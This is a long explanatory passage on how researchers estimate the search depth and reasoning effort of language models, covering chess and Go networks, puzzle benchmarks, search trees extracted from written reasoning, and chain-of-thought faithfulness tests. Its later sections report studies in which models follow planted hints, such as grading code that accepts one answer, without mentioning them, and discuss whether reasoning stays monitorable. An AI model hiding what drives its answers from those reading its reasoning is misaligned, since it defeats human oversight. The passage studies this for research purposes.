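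Predictors like these can also estimate strength directly. A researcher finds the rating at which the network gives a player's recorded moves the highest probability. If each move is on average 5% more probable at one rating than at another, 40 moves favor that rating by 1.05^40, or about 7 to 1. The same approach should work in Go, where, according to *Matilda* (2026), the program KataGo has a network that predicts human moves for a given strength and era. This method doesn't need a stronger engine for comparison. But it doesn't estimate how deeply a player searched, because the network has learned which moves players of each strength make, not how they find them.

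Voting can also raise strength without deeper search. The University at Buffalo notes describe a hypothetical vote in which 1,000 weak players choose each move without consulting each other. If each has a 5% chance of a losing blunder, about 50 will blunder on a given move and the other 950 will outvote them. Regan believes such a crowd could play far above its members' level, though nobody has run the experiment. A network that always plays the most popular human move benefits from the same effect.

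### Strong play without search

Maia plays only at the level of ordinary club players. The usual example of very strong play without search is the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's scores. On Lichess, its rating was very high against people but about 600 points lower against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People resign lost games while programs play on, people and programs rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

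The network gives nearly the same top score to every winning move, so it sometimes switched between ways to win and failed to win the game. In one position it chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five were almost certain to win. The ratings therefore describe a system that reached winning positions without search but sometimes used an engine to finish the game.

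A deep searcher that scored all forced wins equally could drift in the same way, so the drifting doesn't prove a lack of search. Moves that look planned can also mislead, by suggesting planning that didn't happen. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) presents a position from a famous game in which Nigel Short marched his king up the board, and labels it "long-term planning" because a network found the idea. A person would have to plan ahead to find the march, but the network could have found it by rating each step highly. However, researchers have also found some look-ahead inside a related network.

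Puzzle scores are also an unreliable measure of planning. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a small language model with 25 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), only on pairs of positions and best moves. The test was 300 puzzles that ask for checkmate in one, two or three moves. A planner would need to look five plies ahead to work out a checkmate in three. KinGPT solved 74.5% of the puzzles, while the best version of ChessGPT, a chess-trained model more than a hundred times larger, solved 16.1% with a single attempt at each move. Stockfish, searching to depth 20 but set to its weakest level, solved 63.7%, a lower score than KinGPT's despite more search.

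KinGPT's success depended heavily on its training data. A version trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games against itself, instead of 13 million puzzle positions, solved only 2.1% of the test puzzles. Tang takes the results as evidence of pattern-matching. The test puzzles were not in the training data, so the puzzle-trained model did more than recall stored answers, but it had seen many similar puzzles.

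### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

If a system relies on stored results, its play should get worse in positions unlike those it learned from. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested this with 1,500 positions in three equal groups. The first group contained familiar positions, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second came from playing ten random moves for each side from the starting position. The third had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

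Each model had to name the best move. Stockfish measured how much each move lost in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), capped at 1,000. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the average loss. The figures marked "about" follow from the percentages and averages that Pleiss and colleagues report.

| Model and setting | Familiar | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
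| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest thinking level | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | about 51 | about 493 | about 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | about 72 | 299 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the levels are out of date, but they all show the same pattern. With little or no written reasoning, the models play well in familiar positions and very badly in positions with randomly placed pieces. An observer who tested them only on common openings would have greatly overestimated how well they could work out a move.

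The random positions may also be harder in themselves. Leela, which had two seconds per position, lost about 4 centipawns on familiar positions and 54 on those with randomly placed pieces. Pleiss and colleagues therefore put more weight on illegal moves, since the rules are the same in every position. Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 51.6% with randomly placed pieces, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Nearly half of Claude's illegal answers were badly formatted, though the researchers found the same pattern when they read the moves in a different notation. Illegal moves are a sign that a model has lost track of the board, but they don't measure how far ahead it looked, because a model that misplaces a bishop can search deeply and still propose an illegal move.

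Written reasoning helped GPT-5 in all three groups. The model used an average of about 3,400 tokens on familiar positions, 11,800 after random moves and 17,000 on randomly placed pieces. Pleiss and colleagues calculate that each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% on familiar positions but by only 3.8% on randomly placed pieces. They infer that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorization.

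That inference is weaker than it looks, because each figure is the total percentage reduction in loss divided by the number of tokens, and a loss can't fall by more than 100%. Even if GPT-5 had played perfectly with randomly placed pieces, using 17,000 tokens would have limited the figure to 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. Reasoning reduced the loss by about 547 centipawns per move in those positions, compared with about 40 in familiar ones. The extra tokens clearly improved play where stored results were least likely to help, but we can't tell from their number whether GPT-5 used them to compare future moves or to keep track of the pieces.

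## Search trees in the written reasoning of language models

The text of a model's written reasoning may show what the model used it for, which a token count can't. Suppose a language model faces the position from the worked example, where White can capture a knight with the queen or fork a rook and a bishop. It writes: "The queen could take the knight, but a pawn would take the queen. The knight could fork the rook and the bishop. If Black saves the rook, I win the bishop. Capturing with the queen still looks bad, so I'll fork."

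The text is about 40 words long. It covers two candidate moves, so its breadth is two. It follows the capture for two plies and the fork for three, so its maximum depth is three plies. It also returns once to a move it had already examined, which researchers call backtracking. The five moves it mentions form a small search tree. These counts describe what the model wrote, which may differ from what it computed.

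### Tokens as a measure of effort

The token count is the easiest measure of effort to get. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses it because no other measure was available for every model in the study, and warns that different companies' counts aren't fully comparable.

Models generally write more on harder problems. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* with 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 used about 4,200 tokens per puzzle at the easiest level and 19,900 at the hardest, while its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. Kimi K2, an open model, used 61,300 tokens at the hardest level and solved 1% of the puzzles. The researchers also split the reasoning of open models into separate claims and found that longer texts mostly contained more checking rather than longer chains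 of steps toward the solution.

But models don't always write more about harder problems. Berdoz and colleagues review research from 2025 in which models wrote too much about trivial problems or abandoned promising lines of thought too early. In one of these studies, Shojaee and colleagues found that models wrote less as puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed. *OckBench* (2025) found no such drop across nine settings of OpenAI models. Their token use varied widely and was often large on problems they rarely solved. A short text on a hard problem may therefore mean that the model saw the answer quickly or that it gave up.

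Wrong answers also tend to be longer. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5 used an average of 11,856 tokens when it was wrong and 6,370 when it was right. Hard problems could explain this, because they lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers to each question from eight model variants. Length and accuracy had an average correlation of −0.59, but the relationship depended on the model's reasoning effort setting. Longer answers from GPT-OSS-120B were more accurate on three of the four tests at low effort, but less accurate on all four at high effort. Each individual correlation is rough because it compares only five groups of answers.

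Effort settings let a tester change how much a model writes without changing its weights. Comparing settings is therefore more useful than comparing models, which differ in many other ways. However, the extra text may not help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that higher settings made no significant difference on two tests of reasoning about what other people think.

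*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) proposes measuring only the reasoning a model needed. The method cuts the text off after each step and finds the fewest steps after which the model can give the right answer. If a model writes 50 steps but could have answered correctly after 12, the measure is 12. It is zero if the model needed no written steps. The method requires knowing the right answer and doesn't show what the model did in the 12 useful steps.

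For most proprietary models, outside researchers can read only a summary of the reasoning. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 600 to 900 tokens per problem for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which shows summaries, and 21,300 to 31,800 for Kimi-K2.5, which shows its full reasoning. These counts can't be used to tell which model reasoned more. A summary can also leave out the rejected moves and dead ends needed to build a search tree, so studies of such trees rely mainly on open models.

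### Turning text into trees

The most detailed study of this kind is the four-in-a-row experiment by Chen and colleagues (a different group from Chen, Peng and colleagues). They chose the game because it probably appears less often than chess in training data, and because van Opheusden and colleagues had already fitted a search model to human players.

The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models in which every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. Thirteen of the models showed only summaries of their reasoning. The other 14 (counting GPT-OSS-120B twice, at medium and high effort) produced 9,696 complete reasoning texts. GPT-5 then converted each text into a tree, with the moves the player considered making on the first level, the opponent's replies on the second, and so on. The researchers instructed it to include only moves that the text explicitly considered.

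A person did the same by hand for 140 of the texts. The two trees agreed on maximum depth in 98.6% of cases and on breadth in 87.9%. They were identical in 75.0%, and when they differed, they typically did so by a single move. GPT-5 was less accurate at deeper levels, but it added about as many moves there as it missed, so its errors shouldn't make the trees look systematically too shallow. A simpler program that searched for coordinates found 18.1 per text, while the human annotator counted 6.3 moves. Most of the extra coordinates came from models describing the board, so counting every square they mention would greatly overstate their search.

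### Breadth, depth and winning

The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies and averages for individual models ranging from 1.00 to 3.48. Models with larger trees won more games. When Chen and colleagues predicted models' win rates from breadth and depth together, breadth was a significant predictor and depth added nothing.

This is weak evidence that depth is useless. The analysis has at most 14 data points, and models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The models also differed in training and size. The two versions of GPT-OSS-120B are a better comparison because they had the same weights. The high-effort version produced larger trees and won more often, so the additional reasoning helped. But the gain may not have come from the larger trees, because the high-effort version may also have read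 the board more carefully.

Chen and colleagues conclude that language models search less deeply than people, whose estimated depths in this game were 4 to 6 plies. They acknowledge that the two figures come from different methods. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated the human depth by fitting a search model to people's moves, so it isn't a literal count, while the language models' depth comes from their written reasoning. It would be fairer to ask people to write out their thoughts, or to fit the same search model to the language models' moves without using their text.

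### Four rules for choosing a move

A model may write out a long line of moves that has no effect on the move it chooses. To find out which parts of the trees affected the choice, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for predicting a model's move. All four score positions with an evaluation function h based on patterns of pieces, like the one in the human model, and give higher-scoring moves a higher probability.

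- The full-tree rule scores the position at the end of each written line and passes the scores back by minimax.
- The one-ply rule scores the position right after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree. The researchers call it "myopic".
- The discounted rule mixes the two, with a weight γ between 0 and 1 on what lies deeper.
- The no-tree rule ignores the text and gives every legal move its one-ply score.

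Under the discounted rule, the value of a position with written continuations is

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · V(best next position in the tree),

where "best" has the same meaning as in minimax. With γ = 1 this is the full-tree rule, and with γ = 0 it is the one-ply rule. The table applies the rules to the short chess text above, counting only pieces.

| Rule | Queen takes knight | Fork | Preferred move |
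|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | −6 | +3 | Fork |
| One-ply | +3 | 0 | Queen takes knight |
| Discounted, γ = 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.19 | Queen takes knight |
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | −1.5 | +0.75 | Fork |

The one-ply rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. On 1,748 turns, only one of the two rules predicted the right move, and it was the one-ply rule on 1,236 of them. The fitted value of γ was close to zero for every model, so adding the deeper positions didn't help.

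The no-tree rule did worst, which suggests that the written candidates help predict the model's choice. Part of the other rules' advantage is automatic, because they had fewer moves to choose from and the analysis left out turns where the model played a move it hadn't considered in writing. The list of candidates was most informative for models that considered only a few moves. For these models, much of the decision may lie in which moves they mention, and the text doesn't show how they picked those.

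The researchers checked the method by simulating players that followed either the full-tree or the one-ply rule and testing whether the fit could distinguish them. It could for 12 of the 13 models. When they repeated the analysis with a more general evaluation function, the one-ply rule still fit every model better than the full-tree rule, but γ was no longer near zero for three models. It was 0.21 and 0.23 for two of them and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. In the chess example, a γ above about 0.30 changes the choice from the capture to the fork, so for at least one model, the conclusion that deeper lines have almost no influence on the choice of move depends on the evaluation function.

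The success of the one-ply rule also does not rule out lookahead, because evaluation can substitute for search. A player who avoids leaving the opponent with an open three-in-a-row makes the same choice as one who imagines the opponent completing it on the next ply. Models won more often if their fitted evaluation gave more weight to the opponent's threats.

The other reason is that the written trees are incomplete. The 140 texts annotated by hand contained 800 candidate moves but only 186 opponent replies, so most candidates had no written reply. The full-tree rule therefore often has to compare a move scored after the opponent's reply with one scored before it, which is like stopping one line halfway through an exchange of queens. The rule also ignores any verdict in the text, such as a statement that a line wins by force. A model could use its deep lines sensibly and still fit this rule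 badly. The simulations don't test for this problem because the simulated players followed the full-tree rule exactly.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also tested the role of the text directly in three models by deleting parts of it and asking the model to choose again. Claude Opus 4.7 labeled each paragraph with the candidate move it discussed and how many plies ahead it went.

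In every case they removed the final decision so the model couldn't copy it. They then removed the whole branch about the chosen move, meaning every paragraph that analyzed the move, along with any comparisons that mentioned it. Finally, they restored the paragraphs that dealt only with the player's own first move, then those that dealt only with the opponent's replies. As a control, they did the same with the largest branch about a rejected move. The table shows how often each of the three models changed its move.

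| Text missing from the reasoning | Chosen move's branch (%) | Largest rejected branch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0, 38.8, 60.2 | 1.2, 0.0, 0.4 |
| Same, with first-ply paragraphs restored | 4.1, 2.5, 4.5 | 2.1, 0.0, 1.7 |
| Same, with second-ply paragraphs also restored | 3.7, 2.1, 2.4 | 1.7, 0.0, 1.7 |

Removing only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The large effect of removing the chosen branch is good evidence that these models used what they had written about the move. With the shallow paragraphs restored, the models nearly always made their original choice, even without the deeper analysis. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but don't act on it.

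The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the shallow paragraphs may contain the results of the deep ones. Suppose a model works through a five-ply line and writes in a new paragraph that its first move looks strong. That paragraph mentions only the first move, so the researchers would restore it. The model could then use that assessment alone to repeat its choice, although it needed the deep line to reach the assessment. A stricter test would also delete such assessments, or change a deep line so that it leads to a different conclusion.

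A model may also recompute a deleted line without writing it out. The researchers gave each model only 64 tokens to answer, which left almost no room for new written analysis. Even with the whole branch missing, the three models made the same move in 68.0%, 61.2% and 39.8% of turns. They may have recomputed the branch internally, or found enough information in the description of the board, which the researchers left in place.

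Deep lines may also serve only to confirm a choice already made. A player who checks a promising move and finds nothing wrong will play the move they would have played anyway, but they would have switched if the check had exposed a mistake. Deleting checks that found nothing wrong therefore makes checking look useless. The control for rejected moves partly addresses this. It restored only the shallow paragraphs about a rejected move, leaving out any deeper refutation, and the models still rarely changed their choice. But a verdict that the move looks weak could again have remained in the text, and the control used the largest rejected branch, which need not be one where a deep line had exposed a problem.

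The written lines can even describe the wrong position. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives examples from a model trained to play on a three-by-three board. In one, the model wrote that the board had two O's and one empty square, when it had one O and six empty squares, yet the model still chose the best move. The error evidently did not determine the choice, and a tree extracted from the text would be a poor record of how the model found the move.

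The evidence for shallow choices also comes from one game and from models that newer ones have surpassed. The tournament included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but the tree analysis excluded them because they showed only summaries of their reasoning. The results support the narrower conclusion that, in four-in-a-row, these models' written search was mostly shallow and they could usually repeat a choice without the text of their deeper lines.

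### Where the search goes

A second study of written search trees, by Bai and colleagues, suggests that raw depth and size are also poor guides to performance in Go. The study used life-and-death problems, in which the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. Its trees also record whether the text describes each line of play as won, lost or unclear, which the four-in-a-row trees leave out.

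Kimi-K2.5 solved 52.0% of the easy problems when it could choose from four candidate moves and 27.8% when it had to find its own. It solved 4.4% of the hard problems when it had no candidates. Yet the maximum depth of its written lines stayed between 4.6 and 5.3 plies throughout. This is much deeper than in four-in-a-row, so a figure such as 1.78 plies applies to models playing a particular game and is not a general limit on the depth of their written lines.

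On the easy problems without candidates, an unguided Monte Carlo search built trees of about 7,800 positions and solved 5%. KataGo, which uses a neural network to guide its search, solved 49% with the same search allowance. Kimi's trees contained about 25 moves on average, yet it solved more than five times as many problems as the unguided search. It must have used knowledge that the trees don't show to choose its moves.

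Bai and colleagues therefore measure how much of the search goes to the correct move and how early the model considers it. This score follows accuracy more closely than a token-based measure does. That relationship is partly built into the score, because a model that considers the correct move first gets a higher score and is also more likely to play that move. An observer can calculate the score only for problems with known solutions.

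### Success against required depth

Tests can avoid relying on written reasoning by varying how long a solution has to be, so they also work with models that show only summaries. In *CubeBench*, a solver program confirmed the shortest solution to each scrambled Rubik's Cube by finding one of that length and ruling out anything shorter. The benchmark has five scrambles at each of eight depths: 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 turns. GPT-5 did well up to four turns and every model failed at eight, but the benchmark has no scrambles between those depths, so it can't show where in that range the limit lies.

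GPT-5's successes also can't be attributed to planning in its own reasoning, because the models could write and run code. GPT-5's programs averaged about 86,000 turns per problem on the easier scrambles. When the researchers stopped it from using code to control its search, its success rate on these 20 problems fell from 75% to 25%. Grok-4, which had searched very little, rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of only two problems.

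The use of code also helps explain the sudden failure at eight turns. There are 12 possible turns at each step, so a program can easily try all 20,736 sequences of four turns, but there are about 430 million sequences of eight. The models' programs needed better ways of ruling out sequences, and *CubeBench* found that even GPT-5's methods were not good enough. With access to a ready-made solver, GPT-5 solved at least 95% of the problems at depths of eight and above, so it could read the cube and carry out a plan.

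Newer models can write such a solver themselves. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which five models were asked to write a program that solves the cube without using an existing solver package. Three of the programs solved all 300 test scrambles. The models had to design a search, but the computer carried it out, so the results don't measure how far ahead the models could look on their own.

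Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked seven models to give a complete list of moves for four-by-four sliding puzzles, without tools or feedback. The shortest solutions ranged from 10 to 60 moves. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 solved every puzzle. Although the puzzles are different, earlier models' failures at eight turns of a cube are therefore no guide to what current models can do in a single answer.

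The strongest models did become less efficient. On puzzles whose shortest solutions took 50 or 60 moves, Astra used about 71 more moves than necessary on average. It may have searched for a short solution and missed it, or followed a fixed method, such as putting one tile in place at a time. Cheng and Ling didn't measure how many tokens the models used, which might have helped to distinguish these explanations.

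A 60-move solution doesn't imply that the system searched 60 moves ahead. To be sure of the shortest solution's length, Cheng and Ling used only puzzles that can be solved with every move bringing a tile one square closer to its goal. A planner that looks only one move ahead and counts the remaining distance can therefore make a lot of progress, though it may sometimes choose wrongly between two promising moves. Puzzles that require temporarily moving a tile away from its goal would be a better test for deep search.

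Failure is just as hard to interpret. *SokoBench* (2026), which uses box-pushing puzzles, suggests that models may fail because they can't reliably perform basic operations, not because the planning is too hard. In the sliding puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 422 of its 960 attempts at the shorter lengths, and only 33 of those failures contained an illegal move. The low number of illegal moves doesn't rule out basic errors, because a move is legal as long as the empty square stays on the board and avoids blocked squares. A model can therefore lose track of every numbered tile and still produce a legal sequence.

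A problem's size can also be mistaken for its depth. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) separates the two in a test of how well models plan without writing out their steps. Models easily solved large, shallow graphs but failed on a deep one with only 13 points. GPT-5.4 reached a depth of seven steps when given worked examples.

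## Whether written reasoning produces the answer

The number of steps in a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. The count is too low if the text leaves out something that influenced the answer, and too high if it includes work the answer didn't depend on. The same text can do both, as when a chess player writes out five lines of play and then makes a move that a friend had whispered.

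Researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the model mentions it, to find influences that the written reasoning leaves out. To find written steps that don't affect the answer, they change the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes, as Chen and colleagues did when they deleted search branches in four-in-a-row.

### Planted hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces hint tests to Turpin and colleagues. In 2023, they gave models prompts that favored a particular answer, for instance by attributing it to an expert. The models then chose that answer more often, but their written reasoning justified it on other grounds.

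Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in 2025. Its researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors (A), or a piece of grading code that accepts only (A). When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length doesn't show that the reasoning is complete.

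These rates depend on how the test is run. Young repeated the test on 12 open models and collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and DeepSeek-R1's was 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, which may explain part of the difference.

Another part may come from the judge, a language model that classifies whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The AI safety organization Redwood Research ran two judges on the same R1 texts, and Claude 3 Opus reported much less acknowledgment than the newer Claude Opus 4.8. In one text, R1 argued at length for (C), noted that the grading code accepted (B), and answered (B). The newer judge counted this as acknowledging the hint, but the older one did not, because R1 had also argued against relying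 on the code.

Redwood Research tested 30 models, including recent ones, and all of them still followed some hints. The models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right the next time without using the hint, and so has no hint use to acknowledge. Excluding questions that models sometimes solved unaided reduced the gap to 19 points. The GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the wrong hints they followed, but they show only summaries of their reasoning, and the full reasoning may have mentioned those hints. Final answers can also omit hints that the reasoning mentions. In Young's study, a keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users.

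An unmentioned hint affects an estimate of computation less than one might expect from these rates, because reading "the answer is A" takes very little work. A mention rate of 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the reasoning is hidden. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave hints out because mentioning them doesn't advance the reasoning. On this account, the hint often nudges the reasoning in one direction, but the reasoning still helps to produce the answer. A count of the written steps could then be nearly right even though the text omits the hint that influenced them.

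### How much of the text was needed

Researchers look for reasoning a model didn't need to reach its answer by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences. They cut it off after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as it had with the full reasoning.

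The made-up results below are for texts of four sentences.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full text (%) | 40 | 45 | 60 | 95 | 100 |

With no text at all, the model already gives its final answer to 40% of the questions. The third sentence matters most, since it raises the figure by 35 points. If an answer doesn't change again once it matches the final one, then 60% of the questions need at least one sentence, 55% at least two, 40% at least three and 5% all four. The average number of sentences needed is therefore

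0.60 + 0.55 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 1.6,

or 40% of the text. The average hides a large difference between questions, because 40% of them need no sentences and the rest need about 2.7 each. Luck also distorts the curve. A model that guesses among five options will match its later answer 20% of the time, and each lucky match makes the text look unnecessary.

Lanham and colleagues summarize such curves by the area between the curve and 100%, which is zero if the text never changes the answer. The area was 0.44 for algebra word problems and 0.02 for easy science questions. But answers can depend on the text even when writing it barely improves accuracy. On one set of logic questions, the area was 0.26, the second highest, although writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

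*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a finer measure based on probabilities:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T).

Here p_k is the probability of the final answer after the first k of the T tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and increases as the difference between them grows. A score of zero means the answer was equally probable wherever the researchers cut the text.

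A high score doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. In *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded for high scores on this measure wrote less than models rewarded only for correct answers (316 tokens on average, compared with 1,890), and a smaller share of their steps was informative. *CRoS* argues that truncation doesn't separate a reasoning step's contribution from the effect of losing the information it contains. In a very short text, almost any cut removes something the model needs.

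### Surplus text in reasoning models

Current reasoning models write far more than four sentences, and much of that text comes after the answer has settled. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the small model Qwen3-4B answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Its answer changed in only 32% of cases, and it wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. The 32% depends on the mix of tasks. The answer almost never changed when the task was to choose a software tool, but it changed about half the time on multiple-choice questions.

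The amount of surplus text depends heavily on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the forced answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with the reports of a second model, which read the same partial text and judged whether it pointed to an answer. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the forced answers usually matched the final ones from the start, long before the second model could identify them. On graduate-level science questions, R1's forced answers and the second model's judgments improved at nearly the same rate. The contrast between the two sets of questions was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B. A fixed discount for surplus text would therefore be wrong, even for a single model.

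Models also write surplus reasoning on questions they can't answer correctly without reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded every text where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, then looked in the rest for the sentence that most increased the model's confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, this increase was typically more than four times as large as the next largest. The decisive sentence came 43–68% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, depending on the task, but only 13–23% of the way through a Gemma 4 model's. Two models can therefore write equally long reasoning on the same task but need very different shares of it.

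A forced answer shows that the model could answer from the partial text, not that it had already reached that answer when it wrote the text. *Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable from whether the visible steps caused its internal computation. The model may also recompute the missing reasoning internally, as with the deleted search branches in four-in-a-row. Truncation then measures the least text the model needs to reach the answer, which may be less than it used in the full reasoning.

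Reasoning steps that look empty may still help the model reach its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested steps that an automatic detector had flagged as empty, using 56 combinations of models and benchmarks. These steps were mostly padding on tasks where the model settled its answer early, but on other tasks the model was still working out the answer, and cutting them removed useful computation.

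### Errors and filler

Researchers can also insert an error into the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In one question used by Lanham and colleagues, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to find the percentage of the population that owns at least four, and it correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it continued from the error, arrived at 6%, and picked 4.67% from the options offered. It had evidently used the altered sentence. An unchanged answer would have been harder to interpret, because a model that reads its reasoning carefully may correct the error.

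Scalena and colleagues used a similar test to compare text before and after the decisive sentence. They changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to hard math problems and made the model answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, errors before the decisive point (%) | Answer unchanged, errors after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The model could still read the intact earlier solution when the errors came late, but it had no correct copy to use when they came early, because the researchers had removed everything after the decisive sentence. Changing half of the numbers in the late text still altered 28% of the answers, so a model may be misled by a passage it doesn't need.

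Filler tests check whether written reasoning helps because of its words or only because writing it gives the model extra forward passes. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a string of dots up to the same length. Accuracy didn't improve on any task and fell slightly on some. If the model had been doing useful hidden work while it wrote, the dots might have given it room to do that work and improved its accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the model wasn't storing information in its exact wording.

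These results are evidence that the 2023 model benefited from the content of its reasoning. They don't rule out hidden computation while the model writes meaningful text, because a long row of dots is unlike its training text and may not prompt the same computation. The results also may not hold for newer models, which may have learned to use extra passes better.

### Problems that can't be solved without writing

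The usual objection to the hint tests is that their hints are too easy. A model that can use a hint in a single forward pass doesn't need to write about it, so leaving it out is weak evidence of what the model would leave out on harder problems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by making the hints harder to use.

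The researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, because guessing had distorted the results of earlier tests. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet retried 52 multiple-choice questions it had previously answered wrongly, it got 16 right without a hint. For the new test, the researchers kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

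They wrote 131 clues, ranging from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles. One was a note that the expected answer was the number of characters in a given phrase plus 4,002. They measured how often each model could decode each clue without writing out its reasoning, and counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model's chance of decoding it this way was 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, they found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed how it decoded the clue nor mentioned using one.

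This result depends on a deliberately generous definition, under which a model passes if it shows the calculation, even if it lies about where the calculation came from. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model passes if it writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7. Under the stricter rule that a model must acknowledge the clue, METR found that models were unreliable even with complex clues.

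The generous definition is more useful for counting steps. METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue and decide whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases where it had and wrongly flagged 3.8% of ordinary solutions. That helps an observer who infers computation from success, because a model that decodes a clue hasn't done the work the problem would normally take. The figures may be too favorable, because the clue cases used problems the model couldn't solve, the ordinary cases used problems it could, and the prompts pushed models to use the clues.

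Emmons and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated their test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered 60 science questions that it could usually get right. Simple hints stated a wrong answer, while complex hints required the model to calculate it. In an example from Dhoot's post on the study, letters stand for numbers, starting with A = 0, and the hinted answer is (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C.

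The researchers measured how often a model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was near zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but it almost always acknowledged them.

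Most of the models followed fewer of the complex hints, so the drop doesn't show that difficulty forced them to disclose what they did. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have been unable to decode a hint, or less likely to accept a wrong answer once it had to reason its way there. METR avoided this problem by using only clues that its models could solve reliably and prompting the models to use them.

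Whether a calculation requires writing also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared how well each model decoded hints with and without written reasoning. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, writing greatly improved most models' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.5's by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. If Opus 4.8 gives the result of such a multiplication without showing the steps, an observer can't assume that the steps were too hard for it to do internally, although that would be a reasonable assumption about most of the other models.

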